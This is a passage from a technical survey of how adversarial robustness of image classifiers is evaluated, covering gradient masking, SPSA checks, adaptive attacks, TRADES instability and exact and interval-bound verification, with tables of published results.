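The fraction measures the slope of the loss along v. If the loss is linear, this slope is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of v. Multiplying the fraction by v gives, for each pixel value, its own gradient entry plus noise from all the others. This noise averages to zero over many draws of v.

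The SPSA gradient estimate needs only two loss values per draw, but it is very noisy. If all the gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values are equally large, a single draw gets the sign of a given entry right about 51% of the time, and an average over 1,000 draws gets it right about 72% of the time. SPSA is therefore far too slow to use inside adversarial training.

SPSA has an advantage over the exact gradient because it compares the loss at two points a finite distance apart. The exact gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, where rounding may have made the loss flat or small ripples may point the wrong way. At ε = 2/255, transfer attacks left an ImageNet classifier behind JPEG compression with 15% accuracy, and SPSA reduced this to zero. SPSA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence, on CIFAR-10 from 75% under transfer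 attacks to 10%.

Uesato and colleagues also used SPSA on a network they had trained with PGD, to check whether the training had caused gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of all images. This is some evidence against masking, though they call it far from conclusive.

Researchers still use this check. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested classifiers that label an input by its similarity to the training examples. Random-feature classifiers are a faster approximation that adds up many randomly chosen waves. In the version that approximates the Laplacian kernel, one common measure of similarity, SPSA revealed strong masking. The table gives accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes:

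| ε | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the method's random draw of wave frequencies, which occasionally produces very high ones. A wave's slope grows with its frequency but its height does not, so a few high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient while hardly changing the output over a larger distance. A version based on the Gaussian kernel, which draws fewer extreme frequencies, showed no such effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 and 49.2% under SPSA.

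Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA never did better than PGD on their other models, and concluded that those models did not mask gradients. This is limited evidence, because SPSA can miss many errors that PGD finds. Against one support vector machine on KMNIST at ε = 40/255, accuracy was 69.2% under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD, so SPSA could easily miss errors that PGD also misses. All their attacks on images also maximized cross-entropy, so the comparison cannot detect problems with that loss. Their main conclusion, that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks, would be more convincing if it had also held under the targeted DLR attack.

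### When computer arithmetic removes the gradient

Masking can also appear in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that several networks became almost perfectly confident.

One of them, a 20-layer network called ResNet-20, gave a marked bubble a score of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should then be about e^−97.8, or 3 × 10^−43. The smallest number that the usual 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 10^−38, and the computer returned zero. The probability of "marked" was rounded to exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each score is the probability minus the label:

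```
marked:  1 − 1 = 0
blank:   0 − 0 = 0
```

Backpropagation multiplies these zeros through every earlier layer, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD stays where it is. On a similar-looking image, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1 and the probability of "blank" was 1.3 × 10^−16, which produced a tiny gradient. That was enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack works normally until the gradient reaches zero.

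For the ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 test images of that kind. A random start does not reliably fix this when zero gradients are so common. Some GPUs speed up training by storing numbers with fewer digits, which can make the problem worse.

Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two class scores. This difference is the numerator of the DLR loss, whose denominator needs at least three classes. The table shows accuracy under APGD with each loss. The second and third networks were also trained on artificial marks that were hard to classify.

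| Network | Loss used by the attack | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
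| VGG-16, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks added | Score difference | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy means the attack has failed. But masked gradients do not always hide errors. At 8/255, the first ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy even under the attack that worked, while masking in the second hid the model's total failure.

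### Five warning signs

In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack:

1. **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** An iterative attack has more chances to find an error, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
2. **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra information must be misleading the search.
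3. **An attack without a size limit does not succeed on every image.** Such an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
4. **Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.** If 100,000 or so random points in the box include an error, a search guided by useful gradients should have found one.
5. **A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.** The larger box contains every change in the smaller one, so success should never fall, and it should rise clearly when ε grows a lot.

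The ballot networks show the third and fifth signs, and the Laplacian random-feature classifier shows the second. In each case, the evaluator detects the failure by comparing the attack with a second attack or with a result that must be true. If every attack in the comparison fails for the same reason, the comparison may show no sign of it. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass.

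Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, gave a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with PGD-10, first in the ordinary way and then with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. At ε = 4/255, the results were:

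| Network | PGD-10 | PGD-10 with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 50.9% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise in the internal signals, one strength per layer | 55.1% | 42.6% |

The noise appeared to add between 4 and 12 points of robustness, but when the attack used averaged gradients, all three noisy networks did worse than the one without noise. Such a defence avoids the first warning sign because the noise weakens both one-step and iterative attacks, so the iterative attack remains stronger, as it did in these experiments.

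The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues cite the original paper for the five tests and do not report running all of them on their own networks. It is still good evidence that a defence can avoid the signs of gradient masking while its claimed improvement comes from masking. The signs remain useful because a defence that shows one of them has an evaluation that needs fixing.

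### Looking inside a failed attack

An evaluator can also examine the attack's path instead of comparing final accuracies. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks of this kind, each of which suggests a repair:

| What the check finds | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or does not exist | Use a smooth stand-in, as in BPDA |
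| The loss varies when the network sees the same input again | Average over the randomness |
| The attack passed through an error but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point found |
| The loss was still rising when the attack stopped | Take more steps or change the step size |
| The examples fool the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the real model |
| The attack fails even without a size limit | Change the loss function |

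The third check looks for what Pintor and colleagues call silent success, a simple programming mistake in which the evaluation counts an image as robust even though the attack found an adversarial example. APGD avoids this by keeping the best point it finds. The second check would flag Parametric Noise Injection, since its output changes from one run to the next.

These checks are more useful than the five warning signs because they help locate the problem, but like FOSC, they can miss a search that has converged to a suboptimal local maximum.

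### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, and sometimes this takes only a small change to a standard attack. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that had won a 2017 defence competition. Its designers' "white-box" test had used adversarial examples computed on the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. The denoiser was differentiable, so they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero.

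In another case, the researchers had to change the attacker's objective. A detector flagged images with low probability under a generative model and caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10. When the researchers instead searched for images that were both misclassified and probable under that model, the detector caught none of them.

By 2020, researchers knew they should run adaptive attacks, but many of the attacks they ran were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models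 in the 2020 study, some of which had almost no accuracy under the adaptive attacks.

The same work also presents a defence on which AutoAttack fails badly. The researchers put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, using PGD as the attack. They used a very low learning rate and at most one pass through the data, so the denoiser hardly changed the image. An undefended ResNet-18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. BPDA, which skipped the denoiser when computing the gradient, reduced this accuracy to zero. Training against a multi-step attack had therefore not prevented masking. It is unclear why so little training has this effect.

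Square broke almost all the images on this single network, so the full AutoAttack would have exposed it. To stop Square as well, the researchers trained three such networks and had the defence pick one at random for every query. Square decides whether to keep a patch by comparing scores, and it can no longer tell whether the patch or the switch between networks changed the score. The table shows the version whose classifiers had also gone through adversarial training at ε = 2/255. The attacks used ε = 8/255 on 500 images:

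| Defence | No attack | APGD and other gradient attacks | Square added | Transfer from the classifier without the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Three networks, chosen at random | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The 90.8% was measured with AutoAttack's settings for random defences, which average gradients over 20 draws, and with the Square attack added. That score would have put the ensemble far ahead of the best defences on RobustBench, which scored about 71%. RobustBench does not accept random defences like this one, but a researcher who ran AutoAttack privately could have been misled.

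The combination of masked gradients and random choice made both kinds of search fail. Randomness alone does not explain the failure, because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ensembles of three different architectures without the denoiser to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average for the three individual networks under PGD. One of the old warning signs still worked for networks with the denoiser, as their accuracy did not reach zero even when ε allowed the attacker to change the image completely.

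The transfer attack that broke the ensemble was simple, but someone had to notice that the denoiser barely changes the image and can therefore be left out. AI agents have begun to do this kind of work, and their partial success on AutoAdvExBench shows that some adaptive attacks can be automated. Newer models would probably do better. The agents in that benchmark failed against most of the real defences, so for now a defence that such an agent fails to break has passed only a weak test.

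## How much multi-step adversarial training overstated robustness

PGD training held up better than almost any other defence in the re-evaluations of 2018. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it does not obscure gradients. Their attacks succeeded on some images, as expected when gradients are useful, and Mądry and colleagues had already run the tests for all five warning signs. Researchers have kept attacking the same networks since then, and their results show how much the original figures overstated robustness.

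### The 2017 networks under later attacks

Mądry and colleagues turned the re-evaluation into a public contest. For *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they trained a network with the recipe from their paper and at first kept its weights secret so that others could try transfer attacks. The strongest transfer attack reduced its accuracy to 63.39%. In December 2017 they released the weights and began ranking white-box attacks. Because this network differs from the one in their paper, its accuracy under PGD-20 started at 47.04% instead of 45.8%. They ran the same contest for handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, in *mnist challenge* (2017). Croce and Hein later attacked both networks with AutoAttack.

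| Network | Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | December 2017 | PGD-20 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | PGD-20, ten restarts | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| MNIST | November 2017 | PGD-100 | 92.52% |
| MNIST | November 2017 | PGD-100, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| MNIST | January 2020 | Square | 88.25% |
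| MNIST | 2020 | AutoAttack | 88.50% |
| MNIST | August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost three points of accuracy, so PGD-20 had missed an error on about one in 16 of the images that withstood it. Ten restarts of PGD found more than half of these errors. On MNIST, a single run of PGD overstated accuracy by at least 4.5 points, and 50 restarts cut this to 1.6.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks also give similar results. APGD left 44.75% accuracy with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the targeted DLR loss, and FAB, which looks for the nearest error instead of the highest loss, left 44.75%. Attacks with such different objectives would probably not give such similar results if the gradients were misleading. Square, which uses no gradients, was much weaker and left 53.10%.

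The MNIST network seems more likely to have masked gradients. In AutoAttack's standard run, Square reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Square outperforming APGD is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients, although the gap here is only two points.

A better attack could still lower these figures, but the CIFAR-10 record fell by only 0.67 points between August 2018 and the release of AutoAttack, and the MNIST record fell by 0.85 points between May 2018 and the end of the contest in 2022. Any remaining errors are hard to find with either gradient attacks or random search.

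### How other defences compare

Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 networks without random components, and their results give context for the three-point loss. The table groups 46 of these networks by how far their accuracy under AutoAttack fell below the claimed accuracy. The examples come from Qin et al., Carmon et al., Mądry et al., Engstrom et al., Kim and Wang, and Zhang and Xu.

| Drop, in percentage points | Networks | Example | Claimed | Re-measured |
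|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Qin, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Under 3 | 18 | Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| 3 to 5 | 8 | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 5 to 10 | 8 | Engstrom, ImageNet | 33.4% | 27.6% |
| 10 to 30 | 5 | Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| Over 30 | 6 | Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 36.5% |

The median drop is 3.9 points, but the mean is 9.8 because a minority of networks lost far more than the rest. Two of the three networks missing from the table also lost more than 30 points. Defences with random components did worse. AutoAttack lowered their claimed accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

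These corrections changed the ranking. Of the CIFAR-10 networks tested under a limit of about 8/255 per pixel, 18 had published robust accuracies above the 47.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, but eight of them were in fact less robust. Anyone choosing a defence by its published accuracy in 2019 had a fair chance of picking one worse than the 2017 method.

Many of the large drops in accuracy appear when the attack's loss function is changed. Zhang and Xu's network kept 71.4% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, more than they had claimed, but only 37.5% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The same change of loss changed the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only half a percentage point.

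### Logit pairing

One of the largest failures began as an attempt to extend PGD training to ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that the usual method kept only 1.5% accuracy there under a white-box PGD attack, and that their own method raised this to 27.9%. It adds a penalty when the network's class scores, or logits, differ between a clean image and its attacked copy:

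```
minimize over θ:   average of  L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ*) )
```

Here f(x) is the list of scores, D measures the distance between two such lists, λ is the weight of the penalty, and δ* is the change the attack found.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Under a targeted attack at ε = 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the target label on 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. By their account, the 27.9% accuracy in their paper and the 0.6% under this attack were measured on different networks.

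The attack was ordinary PGD with more steps. The released evaluation code ran 20 steps, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Engstrom and colleagues then ran up to 1,000 steps. They also plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier. PGD climbed this surface more slowly but still found misclassified inputs.

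They also pointed out how far the method departs from the min-max formula. The ordinary loss applies to the clean image, and the attacked image enters only through the penalty. The training attack also targeted a particular wrong class instead of maximizing the loss. A network can lower the penalty by giving similar scores throughout the box, which would be real robustness, or by having a loss surface on which the attack stops at a point with similar scores.

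*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested adversarial logit pairing and two other methods from the paper that introduced it. These two take less computation because they don't run an attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the scores of pairs of clean images similar, and logit squeezing keeps the scores small. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3. The default attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01, and the stronger one takes 200 steps of size about 0.2.

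| Training method | Default PGD | Longer PGD, larger steps | The same, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Both low-compute methods lost nearly all their apparent robustness. Around some digits, only a few of the 10,000 random starts led to a high loss, so a single run would usually miss the error. With one start, SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values, left the squeezed network at 54.1% accuracy. An evaluator who used SPSA to check for masking would still have overstated the network's accuracy roughly tenfold.

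Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST than the ImageNet result suggests. It is hard to tell whether the method adds anything to PGD training, because the differences are about as large as the sampling error on 1,000 digits, roughly one percentage point. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the small gains they saw reflected real robustness or came from the distorted loss surface.

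Their other experiments show a weakness in the evaluation of PGD training too. On CIFAR-10 they used a small network and ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit. A standard PGD-trained network kept 16.0% accuracy under PGD-10 and 6.7% under 400 larger steps with 100 restarts. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 25.5% and 16.3%. PGD-10 overstated the accuracy of these networks under attack by about nine points. The three-point figure applies to claims at ε = 8/255 that already rested on PGD-20, and it probably does not hold for larger perturbations or weaker tests.

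### TRADES and the luck of the random seed

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is among the most widely used successors of PGD training. Its formula resembles that of logit pairing:

```
minimize over θ:   average of  CE( f(x), y ) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

δ in S
```

In this formula, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The attacker looks for the change that moves the output furthest from the clean output, and β sets the weight of that difference relative to clean accuracy.

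On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the original TRADES network from a claimed 56.4% to 53.1%, about the same loss as for PGD training. But Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the method sometimes produces masked gradients, and that two runs with identical settings can differ only because of the random seed. The table shows two such runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at ε = 8/255:

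| Run | No attack | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run scores higher than the regular run on clean images and under PGD-10, but is about half as robust under AutoAttack. A researcher who compared the two with PGD-10 would therefore have chosen the less robust one. Tuning a method with PGD-10 favours the settings and seeds that mask gradients, which makes the problem worse than its frequency suggests.

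Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square. They trained ten networks for each combination of β and batch size (the number of images per weight update), with a learning rate of 0.1:

| β | Unstable runs, batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
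| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs with β = 3 and a batch size of 128. The number of classes also seems to matter. At a batch size of 256, one of 18 runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with five of nine on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

During unstable periods, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. This also happens after the collapse in single-step training. FOSC, which measures whether an attack has converged, rose sharply within one epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 hardly changed. Some runs later recovered without intervention, and in these runs clean training accuracy dipped and FOSC fell almost to zero, apparently after an unusually large weight update.

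Li and colleagues' remedy imitates this recovery. They compute FOSC on validation images after every epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, they rule out that epoch's weights for the final network and add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. Over several seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, nearly matching the regular runs' 20.1%.

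Increasing β may be a simpler fix. When Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate in stages during training, as is common, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.8% with β = 1, 22.9% with β = 3 and 24.4% with β = 6. The largest β was the least prone to masking and the most robust, though clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 55.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust TRADES without their remedy as a baseline on tasks with several classes. Their results support a narrower warning against using small values of β on tasks with many classes and against reporting only PGD-10 results.

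### Distances the network was not trained on

PGD training usually limits the change to each pixel. Other attacks instead limit the total length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of its absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only on per-pixel changes of up to 0.3 and reported that it also had quite good accuracy against perturbations of length 4.5, but much of that robustness was false.

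Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the problem to thresholding. Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). If the network in effect rounds each pixel at about 0.5, a change of 0.3 to these pixels has no effect, so the network is truly robust to small changes, even if they affect every pixel. But an attacker allowed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4 can cross the threshold by moving 64 pixels by 0.5 each, or by turning 16 pixels from black to white. The gradient doesn't point toward these changes because the output stays flat until a pixel reaches the threshold.

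Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found these errors by changing how PGD chooses its direction. They add random noise to the image many times, compute the gradient at each noisy copy, and step along the average. They derive this as an approximation to the direction in which the loss curves most. It may also work because noise pushes some pixels close enough to the threshold for the gradient to register them. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, with a total length of up to 4 or a per-pixel change of up to 0.3:

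| Trained on | PGD, total length | Noise-averaged attack, total length | PGD, per pixel | Noise-averaged attack, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel changes | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Total length | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Both in alternation | 73.2% | 18.3% | 82.2% | 84.2% |

Li, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that multi-step training suffers from the same degenerate minimum as single-step training is too strong for networks trained on one kind of change. The new attack lowered these networks' accuracy on that kind of change by about one point or less. The 92.8% figure was false because thresholding had masked the gradient as a side effect. The inner search had not failed, since the network had never trained against that attack.

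Taking several gradient steps during training does not always prevent gradient masking, even within the set of changes used in training. The network trained on both kinds of change faced a multi-step attack on total length during training, but it still lost 55 points when a better attack searched the same set. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern in networks trained on three kinds of change, which used thresholding against per-pixel attacks and masked the gradient for the other two. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also reports that MNIST networks trained on several kinds of change can withstand gradient attacks but fail against gradient-free ones.

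Tramèr and Boneh report that the network trained on per-pixel changes had a lower loss against gradient attacks that limit the perturbation's total length than a network trained directly against those attacks. Masking would thus have been the better solution by the second network's training objective, but training produced real robustness instead. The existence of a degenerate minimum therefore doesn't tell us whether training will reach it. A network that also needs thresholding for another purpose seems to reach such a minimum easily.

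Li, Chen and colleagues observed nothing similar on CIFAR-10. They suggest that training on it is too hard for the model to reach even a degenerate minimum. Another possible reason is that pixels in colour photographs take many intermediate values, so rounding them would destroy much of the image.

### Masking and overfitting

A robust accuracy measured during training can also be too high because the network has adapted to its training images. This is ordinary overfitting, and it needs a different remedy. The total shortfall splits into two parts:

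```
PGD accuracy on training images − AutoAttack accuracy on test images
   =  ( PGD, training images − PGD, test images )         overfitting
   +  ( PGD, test images − AutoAttack, test images )      errors that PGD missed
```

Overfitting makes accuracy under the same attack differ between training and test images, whereas a gap between attacks on the same images can come from gradient masking or from running too few steps. More training data or earlier stopping can reduce overfitting, but changing the evaluation cannot. The three points that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost came entirely from the difference between attacks, because both measurements used the test set.

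*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that discourages a network from relying on misleading image backgrounds. Under PGD-10, the gap between training and test images was 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 points on ImageNet, compared with 3.5 and 9.5 points for an earlier version of the method.

A small gap between training and test accuracy under PGD-10 is not evidence against masking. If masking weakens the attack equally on training and test images, the two accuracies will agree and both will overstate robustness. Luo and colleagues therefore also report accuracy under AutoAttack, where the new method beat the earlier one by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet. Those gains are better evidence of robustness than the smaller gap.

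### Record accuracies and the number of training steps

The best networks' robust accuracy has since risen far above the 44.0% of 2017. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 71.07% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, according to a copy of the RobustBench ranking from about 2024 on the website of Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who coauthored several of the attacks above. Much of the progress came with larger networks and more training images. One network from 2021 reached 66.10% after training on 100 million additional synthetic images.

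For three of the leaders from 2020 and 2021, the ranking also includes a test with another attack, MultiTargeted. Adding it to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.01 or 0.02 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but MultiTargeted also follows gradients, so it could miss the same errors.

Accuracy on ImageNet is lower even though the usual perturbation limit there, 4/255, is half as large. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein re-tested under that limit in 2020 had 27.6% accuracy. In 2026, Luo and colleagues reported 42.9% under AutoAttack for a convolutional network.

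The training attack has hardly become stronger. Luo and colleagues use ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet, which they say is to balance computation against stability. Comparisons across methods suggest that using fewer steps reduces robustness only slightly at ε = 8/255. In Croce and Hein's tests, Wong and colleagues' single-step network kept 43.2% accuracy, within a point of Mądry and colleagues' seven-step network. With Pan's resets, single-step training also matched multi-step training. Robey and colleagues, however, gained one point of robust accuracy by doubling the steps of their training attack, but lost some clean accuracy.

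None of these comparisons changes only the number of PGD steps used to train a leading network. A direct test would train one such network separately with 2, 10 and 50 steps, keep everything else fixed, and attack all three versions equally hard. This test matters more for ImageNet, because two-step training, like single-step training, can collapse when ε is large enough.

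## Verified bounds on worst-case error

An attack puts an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a proof puts a lower limit on it. Between the two limits are the images that no attack has broken and no proof covers, so the gap measures what is unknown. In the earlier notation, an attack finds a loss g(θ) that is at most the worst loss G(θ), and a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, computes a bound b(θ) that is at least as large:

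```
g(θ) ≤ G(θ) ≤ b(θ)
```

Verifiers usually bound the margin rather than the loss. The margin here is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score, and the verifier tries to prove that it stays above zero for every wrong class and every allowed change to the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof.

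### Solving the inner maximization exactly

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest margin is easy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore gave each undecided unit a switch a. If z can range from l (negative) to u (positive), the output y must satisfy

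```
y ≥ 0,   y ≥ z,   y ≤ u·a,   y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),   a = 0 or 1
```

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The result is a mixed-integer program (a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard software can solve.

Take a network with two units and one input value, which the attacker may change by δ, between −1 and 1:

```
y₁ = max(0, δ + 0.5)
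y₂ = max(0, δ)
m  = y₁ − y₂ + 0.2
```

Each of the two units can be on or off, which gives four combinations. When δ is below −0.5, both units are off and the margin is 0.2. When δ is between −0.5 and 0, only the first is on and the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.7. When δ is above 0, both are on and the margin stays at 0.7. No value of δ turns on only the second unit. The smallest margin is exactly 0.2, so the network is robust.

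k undecided units can have up to 2^k combinations of states. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Exact verification is feasible on some networks because most of their units never change state inside the box. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds on each unit's input, then refine only the bounds that leave a unit undecided.

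The number of units that remain undecided depends heavily on training. A convolutional network with 4,804 units, trained to make proofs easy, had an average of 121 undecided units per MNIST digit, and verification took 3.5 seconds. After PGD training, the same architecture had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds per digit. The solver ran out of time on 3% of the digits.

Where the solver finished on every digit, Tjeng and colleagues could compare PGD with the exact answer:

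| MNIST network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | PGD's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.7 points |
| Convolutional, trained for proofs | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.3 points |
| Convolutional, trained for proofs | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.1 points |
| Convolutional, trained for proofs | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.1 points |
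| Convolutional, trained for proofs | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.8 points |

PGD came close to the worst-case error at small ε but did much worse at large ε. It was far more likely to miss an error when the smallest change that caused one was close to ε in size. More steps and restarts would probably have closed part of the gap, though not necessarily all of it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starts. An exhaustive search found a change within the same limit of 0.1 that made the network classify it as a two.

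These are the most direct measurements of PGD's error available, and they are consistent with later attacks, which lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks by a few percentage points. But only one of the five rows is for a network trained with PGD, and that network has just 400 units.

### Interval bounds

A verifier can save most of this work by settling for a bound that is valid but not exact. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights W and bias c, it writes the incoming intervals as midpoints μ and half-widths r:

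```
new midpoint    = Wμ + c
new half-width  = |W| r         (|W| has every weight made positive)
```

For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the interval. In the two-unit network this gives:

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Input to unit 1, δ + 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | the same |
| y₁ | 0 to 1.5 | the same |
| Input to unit 2, δ | −1 to 1 | the same |
| y₂ | 0 to 1 | the same |
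| Margin, y₁ − y₂ + 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

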